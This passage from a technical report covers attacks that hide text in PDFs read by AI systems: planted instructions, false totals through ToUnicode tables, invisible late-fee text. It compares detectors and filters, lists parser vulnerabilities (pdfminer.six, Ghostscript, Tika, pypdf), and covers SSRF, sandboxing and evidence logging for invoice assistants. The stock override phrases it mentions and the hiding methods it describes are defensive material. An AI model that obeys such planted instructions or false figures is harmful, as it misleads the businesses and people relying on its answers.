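Images also leave out useful hidden content. OneOffTech used the bookmarks and structure tags in very long PDFs to find the relevant passages. This made one client's workflow about 50% faster and cut token use by roughly 70%. Some electronic invoices, such as those in the ZUGFeRD format, carry the amounts in an attached data file that software can read directly. The sender controls that file, like the rest of the PDF, so its total also needs checking against the page.

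Even a page image can contain words that a person would miss. Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that Tesseract could read text one shade away from white on a white background, so his software blurs low-contrast areas before it runs OCR. A system that reads page images may need a similar step, or at least a test file with almost-white text.

### Comparing the two views

Giving the model page images keeps a planted claim from reaching it, but nobody learns that the supplier tried to plant one. Comparing the page images with the extracted text can reveal the attempt. For the disputed invoice, the comparison could work like this.

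1. Draw the page with the renderer that the company's staff use, and run OCR on the picture.
2. Extract the text with the same software, version and settings as the application that feeds the model. A clean result from another extractor would not show what the model receives.
3. Remove harmless differences in form, such as a joined "ff", extra spaces or a word split at the end of a line.
4. Match the words by their position on the page as well as by their spelling.
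5. List the words that appear only in the text, only in the picture, differently in each, or in a different order.
6. Decide which differences matter.

The sentence about the €250 late fee appears only in the text, and the "PAID 3 MARCH" stamp appears only in the picture. The total is €8,400 in one and €4,800 in the other. If the OCR reads the stamp and the total correctly, the comparison can find planted content and omissions.

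The last step is the hardest. Tremblay Taillon and Langlais found that some extractors did well overall, but they describe extraction from scientific articles as far from solved. OCR also makes mistakes. If it misreads one word in 200, a 20-page paper with 500 words per page will have 50 differences even without an attack. A check that flags every difference would raise an alarm for almost every long document.

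Some legitimate text is also invisible. The OCR layer in a scanned PDF should mostly agree with the picture beneath it, so a check that matches words by position would let it through. Wermelinger's "render and compare" method could delete the whole layer, because removing it leaves the picture unchanged. The written description of a photograph, which PDFs can include for blind readers, is harder to check. Its words needn't appear on the page, so comparing words can't show whether it really describes the photograph. An application could leave such descriptions out, or pass them to the model labeled with their source.

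The definition of a material claim can help decide how strict the check should be. On an invoice, the check could require an exact match for amounts, dates, account numbers, names and words such as "not". For other text, it could ignore single-word differences and flag only whole phrases that are missing or added. OCR can also misread an amount, so a mismatch should lead to a second reading at higher resolution or a review by a person, not an automatic accusation against the supplier.

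Liu and Ming propose a similar comparison, which they call dual-view consistency, as a longer-term defence, but they did not build or test it.

### PhantomLint and hidden instructions

PhantomLint avoids many of these decisions by searching only for hidden instructions to language models. Murray released it as open-source software in August 2025. It checks a PDF in four steps.

1. It turns on any hidden layers, enlarges the page area to include text outside the visible part, and divides the text into blocks.
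2. A small language model compares passages in each block with ten stock phrases, such as a request for a positive review or an order to ignore earlier instructions.
3. If a passage resembles one of the phrases, PhantomLint draws the smallest area that contains the block and runs OCR on it.
4. It reports the passage if suspicious words in the stored text are missing from the OCR result.

The small area matters because the same words can also appear in plain view elsewhere on the page. Murray's paper, for instance, prints several such instructions as examples. OCR of the whole page could match the visible copy and wrongly classify the hidden one as visible. PhantomLint falls back on whole-page OCR when a page contains clipping paths, but Murray writes that this doesn't harm accuracy in practice.

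| Murray's test | Documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents with various hiding methods | 16 PDFs and 10 web pages | Found the hidden instruction in all 26 |
| Real documents with hidden instructions | 89 PDFs and 24 web pages | Found at least part of the instruction in all 113 |
| Real documents with visible instructions | 4 PDFs and 2 web pages | No alarms |
| Papers accepted by ICML in 2025 | 3,257 PDFs | 3 alarms, all false |

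Three false alarms in 3,257 papers is a rate of 0.092%, with a plausible range of about 0.03% to 0.27%. Two came from OCR errors on non-English letters and one from a paper with deliberately tiny text.

The detection rate is less informative because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, some nearly identical to PhantomLint's stock phrases. An instruction worded differently might not reach the OCR step. ICML's organisers had also reported hidden instructions in papers they originally accepted, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the instructions before Murray downloaded the files, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

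PhantomLint would almost certainly miss the invoice's false total, since "€8,400" doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases. It would probably miss the hidden late fee too. Wermelinger makes a similar point about job applications, where an obvious command is easy to detect, but an applicant can also gain an advantage by hiding extra experience or a grander job title in a CV.

Developers can replace the phrase list with another detector, because Murray designed the second step to be interchangeable. They could also apply the OCR test to every block, which would catch more hidden claims but raise more false alarms and take longer. Even then, PhantomLint wouldn't find the missing stamp, because it only looks for words that are in the text but not in the picture. It also ignores the order of the words.

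PhantomLint is already slow, taking an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. That is more than three times as long as Liu and Ming's OCR of whole papers took on a newer desktop. The hardware explains part of the difference. PhantomLint runs OCR on only a few blocks, so it probably spends much of the remaining time comparing text with the stock phrases, a step that a developer may be able to speed up.

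### Scanning the file's structure

Liu and Ming built a *static scanner*, which inspects a PDF's internal data without drawing the page. It flags structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, letters that the renderer doesn't paint, layers that are switched off and fonts with incomplete Unicode data. It doesn't search for particular words, so it treats a hidden late fee and a hidden command the same way.

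The scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, over 60 times faster than rendering and OCR on the same computer. It flags all 25 of Liu and Ming's canary documents, but they wrote each rule for the gap it detects, so this self-test shows only that the rules run correctly. It doesn't measure how many unfamiliar attacks the rules would catch.

Liu and Ming also tried their scanner on seven samples from another group's open-source toolkit for PDF attacks. It flagged five and missed the other two, which hid text in the file's metadata and in zero-width characters. Neither method is among the 25 gaps. The test set is tiny, and its hiding methods largely overlap with those the scanner already covered.

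To measure false alarms, they ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. A "high-confidence" finding means that the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap, not that the file is malicious.

| Family of gaps | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence | Academic papers, any finding | Academic papers, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
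| Text declarations | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Invisible text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Storage order | 1.53% | 0% | 3.08% | 0% |
| Incomplete fonts | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

The font alarms are the main problem for academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 font alarms, and all were harmless. By the formula from the previous section, a sample of that size with no attacks can't rule out an attack rate of up to about 10%, but the harmless LaTeX explanation makes a rate that high very unlikely.

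Scanned PDFs with OCR layers also contain invisible text, so the low rate for invisible text is surprising. Perhaps the collections include few such scans, or the rules allow for them. A company that receives many scanned documents should measure the rate on its own files.

For 10,000 academic papers, the scanner would produce about 681 high-confidence alarms for fonts, 2 for text declarations and 4 for invisible text. One paper can trigger several rules, so between 681 and 687 papers would need attention. A person spending three minutes on each would need about 34 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless fonts.

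| Procedure for 10,000 academic papers | Computer time, one paper at a time | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | Under 50 minutes | 681 to 687 with high confidence |
| Static scanner, then rendering and OCR for those papers | About 4.6 hours | Depends on how the results are compared |
| Rendering and OCR for every paper | Over 55 hours | Depends on how the results are compared |
| PhantomLint | About 190 hours on Murray's laptop | About 9 false alarms, with a plausible range of 3 to 27 |

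The combined procedure is over ten times faster than running OCR on everything, and software can handle most of the harmless fonts. But a paper the scanner fails to flag never gets the slower check. PhantomLint's lower number of alarms is not a fair measure of quality, because PhantomLint searches for a much narrower kind of attack.

The reviewers who accepted the study for the IEEE symposium criticised the scanner's rigid rules, which an operator can't adjust to accept a few more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms. They also noted that a PDF can contain one of these structures without being risky, which could make the scanner unsuitable for some uses. Liu and Ming recommend it for deciding which files need a closer check, not for blocking files on its own.

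### Filters built into the parser

Some parsers remove suspicious text themselves. OpenDataLoader, the open-source converter from the earlier tests, has filters that run before the text reaches any other software. Julia's *Stopping Hidden Threats*, a post from the project's team, says these filters are on by default. A developer can switch them off with a single option, so an audit record should include the parser's options as well as its version.

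In Liu and Ming's tests, the filters stopped only three of the eleven kinds of invisible text. Text off the page still came through, even though OpenDataLoader's package description lists "off-page content" among the things it filters. The description and the tests may refer to different versions, but a developer should test each claimed filter either way.

The filters also don't help with false ToUnicode tables or misordered columns, because nothing is hidden in those cases. Liu and Ming write that OpenDataLoader was exposed to incomplete fonts too, but their results table shows no such case.

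Filters can also change between versions. According to its release notes, OpenDataLoader began leaving its separate filter for sensitive data off by default in version 2.0.0. An upgrade could therefore change the text extracted from an ordinary document, even if the filters for hidden text stayed the same.

Kimi's file service removed most hidden paragraphs but let through most short additions to visible text. Liu and Ming attribute this to filtering by chunk. If the service keeps or removes whole blocks of text, a few hidden characters can pass through with the visible words around them. On an invoice, one extra digit after an amount may do more damage than a hidden paragraph.

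### Detectors that learn from examples

A developer can also train software to tell safe PDFs from dangerous ones. To test this approach, Thienpreecha and Subramanian created CrackedPDFs, a collection of 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 artificial one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and worksheets. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain hidden instructions and the other 19,548 do not.

Each document with an instruction has a *matched benign file*, a harmless version made from the same original. Without these files, a detector could score well by recognising a template, a font or some trace of the software that made the attack. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also kept all versions of a document in the same part of the data, so that a detector could not be trained on one version and tested on another.

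Their best detector uses both the file's structure and its extracted text. On 2,919 test files, it found 971 of the 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks found), is 0.960.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here precision is 971 ÷ 1,049, or 92.6%, and recall is 971 ÷ 973, or 99.8%.

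| Detector | What it examines | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Structure and text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees | Structure only | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | Predefined warning signs | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | Structure only | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, Meta's detector for malicious prompts | Extracted text only | 0.390 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text only | 1.000, by a shortcut |

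The word-frequency model's perfect score is misleading. Thienpreecha and Subramanian wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker when they generated the attacks, and added labels to help them verify the files. The model learned to recognise this wording, which a real attacker would have no reason to include. They removed the known markers from the text that the hybrid detector used, and a check found none among its features.

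The hybrid detector classified 95.9% of the 1,946 attacks and matched benign files correctly, which leaves about 80 errors. Two were missed attacks, so almost all of the detector's 78 false alarms must have come from the 973 matched files. It wrongly flagged about 8% of those files and almost none of the other harmless ones.

In all 973 pairs, the hybrid detector gave the file with the hidden instruction a higher score than its harmless partner, which is useful evidence that it detects something about the attack itself. But a company receiving an invoice has no harmless partner to compare it with. It has to choose a fixed score above which to raise an alarm, and the 95.9% figure is closer to that situation.

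The detector did worse on some kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. For instructions spelled out by the first letters of words or lines, it ranked the attack above its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. For messages in microscopic characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score when separating the attacks from all the harmless files. Ranking each attack above its own partner doesn't guarantee that one alarm threshold will work for every document.

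False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 documents contain a hidden instruction, and the detector performs as it did on the full test set. It would find all 10 but flag about 400 harmless documents, so only about one alarm in 41 would be genuine. The results could be better or worse on real documents, because Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested only generated pages and did not include scans or attackers who adapt to the detector.

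Because the training examples all contain instructions, the results give little reason to expect the detector to flag a changed price or a false statement about late fees.

### Choosing a check for the job

These checks behave differently on the disputed invoice, where the false total comes from a ToUnicode table, the late fee is invisible text and the stamp is part of an image.

| Check | False total | Hidden late fee | Missing stamp |
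|---|---|---|---|
| Page images only | Keeps it from the model | Keeps it from the model | Gives the model an image of the stamp |
| Full comparison of picture and text | Finds it if OCR reads the total correctly | Finds it | Finds it if OCR reads the stamp |
| PhantomLint with its default phrases | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |
| Liu and Ming's static scanner | Can flag the font's table | Can flag the known hiding methods | Misses it |
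| OpenDataLoader's filters | Let it through | Remove it for some hiding methods | Do not address it |
| CrackedPDFs' hybrid detector | Not tested | Not tested on false claims | Not tested |

Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports that a person without a lawyer in a recent Connecticut case hid instructions to AI systems in tiny white text in a court filing. A slow check is practical for a few contracts. At a second per page, a law firm with five 60-page contracts could render and read all 300 pages in about five minutes. It could then compare the result with the extracted text and have someone look at every difference in a name, date, amount or negative.

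The firm can give the model page images or the checked OCR transcript. At 4,760 tokens per page, images of one 60-page contract would need about 286,000 tokens, too many for a model with a 200,000-token window. The transcript would usually fit, and the firm could keep it as a record. For any important answer, a lawyer should still read the relevant clauses on the original page.

**A large public archive** needs a first check that takes little compute. The static scanner is a sensible choice, with automatic rendering and OCR for files with font findings. People can then focus on the high-confidence findings for text declarations and invisible text, about 6 per 10,000 academic papers or 74 per 10,000 web PDFs at Liu and Ming's rates. For storage order, using an extractor that sorts text by position is probably better than reviewing hundreds of ordinary tables and columns.

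The archive's operator should also run the full comparison on a random sample of files that the scanner did not flag. Comparing 300 academic papers would take about 100 minutes. If none contains a material difference, the rate of such differences among all unflagged papers is probably below 1%. Almost 100 in 10,000 unflagged papers could still be affected, so an archive that supplies evidence for medical or legal decisions may need a larger sample.

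**A live upload form** has less time to check each file, and an attacker can try many versions. It could run the static scanner first and hold files with high-confidence findings, then render every page of the rest as an image and send the model only those images. At Liu and Ming's web rates, it would hold at most about ten files a day out of 1,000 uploads. The form should set a page limit that the server can handle at busy times, and reject longer files instead of switching to text extraction. Its error message shouldn't name the rule that stopped the file, because that would help an attacker change the next version.

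If the form is for invoices, the application can also check the total and bank account, which determine the payment. It would read them from the picture, extract them separately from the text and from any attached data file, and send the invoice to a clerk if the values differ. With the disputed invoice, the clerk would see both €4,800 and €8,400 before anyone paid.

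## Securing and pinning the parsing software

The upload form described above opens every file that strangers send it, first with a scanner and then with a renderer. Both are complicated programs, and a flaw in either can let a PDF run commands on the server, read private data, or keep the processor so busy that nobody else can use the form. Whoever runs the form should treat every program that opens a PDF as a possible target for attack, even if the text it returns is always correct.

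Each publicly known flaw gets a CVE number that everyone can use to refer to it, and usually a severity score out of 10.

### Running code and writing files

pdfminer.six is the Python library behind one of LangChain's PDF loaders. It comes with tables for converting character codes, stored as "pickles", a Python format for saving data. A pickle can also contain code, which runs as soon as a program loads it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-64512 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a malicious PDF could make pdfminer.six load a pickle from outside the library's own folder. Version 20251107 fixed this.

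The repair was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a remaining flaw in versions before 20251230 that let someone run code if they could place a malicious pickle within the application's reach. The version numbers are dates, and developers who stayed on the November release missed the fix that came 53 days later. INCIBE published its record on 3 February 2026, five weeks after the fix, so anyone who waited for it before upgrading would have kept running a vulnerable version for those five weeks.

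Programs can inherit the flaw without using pdfminer.six directly. For instance, a developer who chose LangChain's PDFPlumberLoader might never have heard of pdfminer.six, which the loader depends on.

In MITRE's *CVE-2025-64512*, the official record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the possible damage as total but did not consider the attack automatable, probably because the PDF needs a second file that the parser can open. A parser with access to only one file would be much harder to attack this way.

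The document converter Unstructured had a flaw that let an attacker write or overwrite files anywhere on the system. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) rates its severity at 9.8. But the attack used Outlook email files with attachments, and it worked only if the developer had switched on attachment processing, according to Kodem's *CVE-2025-64712*. The risk was therefore small for a form that accepted only PDFs, provided the form checked each file's contents and not just its name.

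The same check matters for Ghostscript, a program that draws PDF and PostScript pages. PostScript is a programming language, so Ghostscript runs a PostScript file instead of just reading it. iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* describes an attack, CVE-2026-125396, that disguises PostScript as a PDF or an image. Ghostscript's safe mode should stop a document from running commands, but the malicious file could turn it off. The security firm pwn.ai confirmed that the attack worked in ten products. In the webmail program Roundcube, viewing an email with a disguised attachment was enough to trigger the attack.

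An ordinary PDF can't carry that attack, but it can carry one that exploits CVE-2026-39919, according to SC Media's *Critical Ghostscript vulnerability allows remote code execution*. This attack uses a JPEG 2000 image in the PDF to make Ghostscript write beyond the memory reserved for it. Ghostscript's maintainer, Artifex, fixed both flaws in version 10.08.0, released on 8 September 2026. Neither report mentions any known use by criminals.

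These flaws complicate the advice to give models page images, because an application has to run a renderer to make them. Ghostscript did fairly well in Liu and Ming's parser tests, but those tests measured the text it extracted, not whether a file could take control of the program. Page images are still the better defence against false text, but they move some of the risk to the renderer.

### Reading private files and internal addresses

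Apache Tika extracts text from many file types. Search indexes and document pipelines such as Solr and Elasticsearch use it, according to Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika*. A flaw in Tika, CVE-2025-66516, involved XFA, a kind of form that a PDF can store as XML. XML can refer to material elsewhere, and a parser that follows such references may open a private file or contact an internal server. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, rates the flaw 10, the maximum severity, in its warning *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025).

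*CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) corrected the Tika project's earlier report of the same flaw, which had a different number and named only the PDF module. PDFs reached the flaw through that module, but the faulty code and its fix were in Tika's core, so anyone who had upgraded the module but not the core was still vulnerable. The earlier report also omitted the 1.x releases, which keep their PDF parser in a differently named package.

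Docling had similar problems in its core library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44019* (2026) describes image references that could point to files on the server, and inline data that had no size limit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44023* (2026) reports that, when handling web addresses, the library did too little to restrict which servers it contacted and where it saved downloads.

Microsoft's MarkItDown has an add-on that lets a language model use it to convert files. The security company OX Security found that the add-on would return the contents of restricted files on the user's computer. According to OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft*, Microsoft replied that this was "working as designed", because MarkItDown has only the privileges of the person who starts it. That is accurate, but those privileges may be far too broad for requests from a model, which might be following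 an instruction planted in an invoice. Running the converter under an account that can access only one folder would prevent most of the harm.

### Files that never finish

A parser can also get stuck in an endless loop. In pypdf, an image with no proper ending could cause one during text extraction, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59935* (2026). The project fixed at least five flaws that caused endless loops or very long run times between January and July 2026.

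The severity scores of these flaws are a poor guide to which ones matter. The July loop scored 8.7. A January loop scored 5.1 in OSV's *GHSA-2q4j-m29v-hq73* (2026) and affected only programs that read a PDF's bookmarks. A February loop scored 1.2 in OSV's *GHSA-2rw7-x74f-jg35* (2026), but reading the file was enough to trigger it, so it could disrupt a public upload form as much as the July loop.

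Suppose the form has eight parser processes and no time limit. Eight malicious PDFs would block all of them until someone restarted the server. With a 30-second limit, the form would recover by itself, and an attacker would have to send 16 files a minute to keep it blocked. Limiting uploads per user would make that harder.

PyPDF2, an older version of pypdf under a different name, has at least one of these loops, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1835* (2026). Searching an application's packages only for "pypdf" could therefore miss the affected package.

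The table lists the versions to look for. Where a project needed several repairs, it gives the last one in the records above.

| Software | Possible harm | Affected versions | First version with the fix | Where else it may be running | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pdfminer.six | Runs code | Before 20251230 | 20251230 | PDFPlumber, LangChain loaders | INCIBE |
| Unstructured | Writes files | Before 0.18.18 | 0.18.18 | Applications that import email files | INCIBE |
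| Ghostscript | Runs code | 9.21 to 10.07.1 | 10.08.0 | ImageMagick, WordPress sites | SC Media |
| Apache Tika core | Reads internal data | 1.13 to 3.2.1 | 3.2.2 | Search and document systems | Allison |
| docling-core | Reaches internal addresses and files | 1.5.0 to before 2.74.1 | 2.74.1 | Docling | INCIBE |
| pypdf | Never finishes | Before 6.14.2 | 6.14.2 | LangChain's PyPDFLoader | INCIBE |

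### When the service fetches the PDF itself

Some services accept a web address instead of a file. A server inside a company's network can often reach machines that outsiders can't, such as a staff database. If the server fetches any address a user types in, the user can reach those machines through it. This is called *server-side request forgery*, or SSRF.

Cloud servers are a particular concern because many can request their own login credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. Rankiteo's *Microsoft*, a second-hand summary, reports that the security company BlueRock found this problem in MarkItDown's add-on when it ran on Amazon servers with an older version of the metadata service, where an attacker could obtain any Amazon credentials the server had.

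Blocking a list of private addresses may not be enough. The tool markdownify-mcp had such a filter, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) describes how attackers could get around it with a host name or a chain of redirects. The fetching program has to check the IP address it connects to, and check again after every redirect.

Docling's fixes to its HTML reader are a useful model. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46104 · Pypi · Docling*, Docling now validates addresses and redirects, stops slow connections, and limits the size of downloaded images. Remote fetching is also off by default, which is safer still for applications that don't need it.

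If the vendor fetches the file, the vendor's network is at risk instead of the customer's. iTnews reports that an attacker could, without signing in, get Google's document pipeline to fetch a file from the attacker's server. Google closed that path on 10 November 2026, according to pwn.ai. The report doesn't identify the Google product, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in Gemini's PDF handling.

The more direct danger for the customer is that the file changes between review and processing. A supplier could innocently replace an invoice with a corrected version, or a malicious server could give the reviewer one PDF and the vendor another. The company can avoid this by downloading the invoice once, checking that copy and sending the same bytes to the vendor. Sending the file itself also keeps the document private, since OpenRouter can fetch only publicly accessible PDFs.

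### Isolating the parser

The company with the accounts assistant could process each invoice as follows.

1. **Receive the file in a separate program.** This program stores the original and confirms from its contents that it is a PDF. If the file has to come from a web address, this program does the fetching.
2. **Start a fresh environment for the parser.** A container, which separates a program from others on the same computer, is enough for many internal systems. A virtual machine gives stronger separation and is worth the cost for anonymous uploads.
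3. **Cut off the network and remove all credentials.** The parser needs neither a database password nor the key for the model's API.
4. **Allow access to one input file and one output folder.** The rest of the system should be invisible or read-only.
5. **Limit time, memory and output size.** If the parser reaches a limit, the application should reject the invoice, not pass on whatever text came out before then.
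6. **Delete the environment afterwards.** Another program, which never opens PDFs, sends the text or page images to the model.

With these measures, an attacker exploiting the Tika flaw would have had no internal server to contact and few files to read, and the loops in pypdf would have run for only seconds. The measures can't stop a file from taking over the parser, and an attacker who managed that could still make it return any text for that invoice. The last step matters because, in an environment that handled many files, the same attacker might also alter the totals on other suppliers' invoices.

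Some converters download layout or OCR models the first time they run, so they will fail if they are isolated from the network. The developer has to install those models beforehand and record their versions.

### Pinning versions without falling behind

*Pinning* software means specifying an exact version, so that it changes only when the developer decides. This keeps the extracted text stable, but it also keeps known flaws, so the developer needs a routine for updating. The developer installs the new version in a test system, runs the canary documents and a sample of ordinary invoices through both versions, and reviews every difference before switching. If a flaw lets an attacker run code, it is safer to install the fix at once and compare the outputs afterwards.

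The pin has to cover the libraries the parser depends on as well as the parser itself. The incomplete Tika upgrades are one reason. Averlon's *CVE-2026-24009* describes another. Some versions of docling-core exposed a 2020 flaw in PyYAML, a library for reading YAML data files, but only if the application used an old PyYAML and loaded an untrusted YAML file. A developer who had pinned only docling-core would not have known which version of PyYAML was installed.

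Version numbers can also mislead. Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old version without changing its main number, so a Ghostscript that looks vulnerable may be safe. Distributions can also be slow to release fixes. On 16 October 2026, Pillow, a Python image library, fixed a serious flaw in how it calls Ghostscript. Ten days later, Debian's two latest stable releases still had no fix, according to GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026). GitLab recommends checking the distribution's own security tracker and removing Ghostscript from systems that don't need the affected image format. Many PDF pipelines could do without Ghostscript.

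On a gateway, naming the engine in every request is the nearest thing to pinning.

### Keeping evidence for each answer

If someone disputes an answer months later, the company needs to know what the model received. For each answer it should keep:

- the original PDF, unchanged, and its hash
- the name, version and options of the extractor and renderer
- the extracted text, and any page images sent to the model
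- the route, the exact model name, the question, the answer and the time

A hash shows whether a file has changed but can't recreate it, so the company needs to keep the file as well. The parser should have no access to the stored hashes and files, because a malicious PDF that exploits the parser could otherwise alter evidence of the attack.

Suppose the assistant reported an invoice total of €8,400, but the supplier insists the invoice said €4,800. The hash confirms that both sides have the same file. If the stored text contains €8,400, either the extractor introduced the error or someone planted the figure in the file, and rerunning the same version of the extractor should reproduce it. If the stored text contains €4,800, the model probably made the error. Without the stored text, the company could only run the current software and hope it behaves like the old version.

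OpenRouter's annotations have no field for the engine or its version, so the application has to add the engine's name from its own request. All these records contain the same confidential details as the invoices, so they need the same access rules and deletion dates.

The extracted text is also useful before anyone disputes an answer. Few people will compare the full text of a 60-page contract with the original, but an application can show a clerk the extracted total next to an image of that part of the page.

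### Limiting what the model can do next

Some false text will get through, so the application should restrict what the model can do after it reads an outside file. An assistant that reads invoices needs to return a supplier, an amount and a due date, but it doesn't need to send email, change a bank account or open other files. If it also has to start payments, a separate program can compare the amount with the purchase order and ask a person to approve any difference.

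These restrictions work well against planted instructions, because the model cannot carry them out. They do less against a false price, which can cause a loss through an ordinary, permitted payment. The comparison with the purchase order protects the company from that loss. If no purchase order exists, someone has to look at the page.

### What to expect from a vendor

A customer who relies on a vendor's own file handling depends on what the vendor chooses to disclose.

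| What the customer wants | What the documentation described earlier offers | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when file handling changes | OpenAI's changelog covers some changes; no general promise from the main vendors | Run regular tests and ask for notice in the contract |
| The parser's name and version | Names for Zhipu's parsers and OpenRouter's engines, but no version numbers | Run a pinned parser in-house |
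| The extracted text | Available from Moonshot, Zhipu and OpenRouter's parsing engines | Extract the text in-house and send only that, or send page images |

A large customer may be able to negotiate more than the public manuals offer, especially advance notice. An exact parser version is harder to get, since vendors may change their software often and may not want attackers to know which flaws to try. One benefit of a hosted parser is that the vendor can fix a flaw like Ghostscript's on every server without waiting for customers to act, although customers usually can't check that it has.

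Extraction gaps are harder to report than flaws that let an attacker run code. Liu and Ming sent reports, with synthetic PDFs and suggested defences, to the seven vendors through security, safety or product-feedback channels. They said coordination was ongoing, and they did not treat a vendor's response as confirmation that the problem affected that vendor.

Liu and Ming don't connect the improvement with GPT-5.5 to these reports, and OpenAI could have made the change for another reason. Some vendors may decide there is nothing to fix, as Microsoft did with MarkItDown, since the PDF standard doesn't require the text to match the page. A customer who needs a particular gap closed should ask the vendor about that specific gap, and resend the matching canary document after any promised fix.
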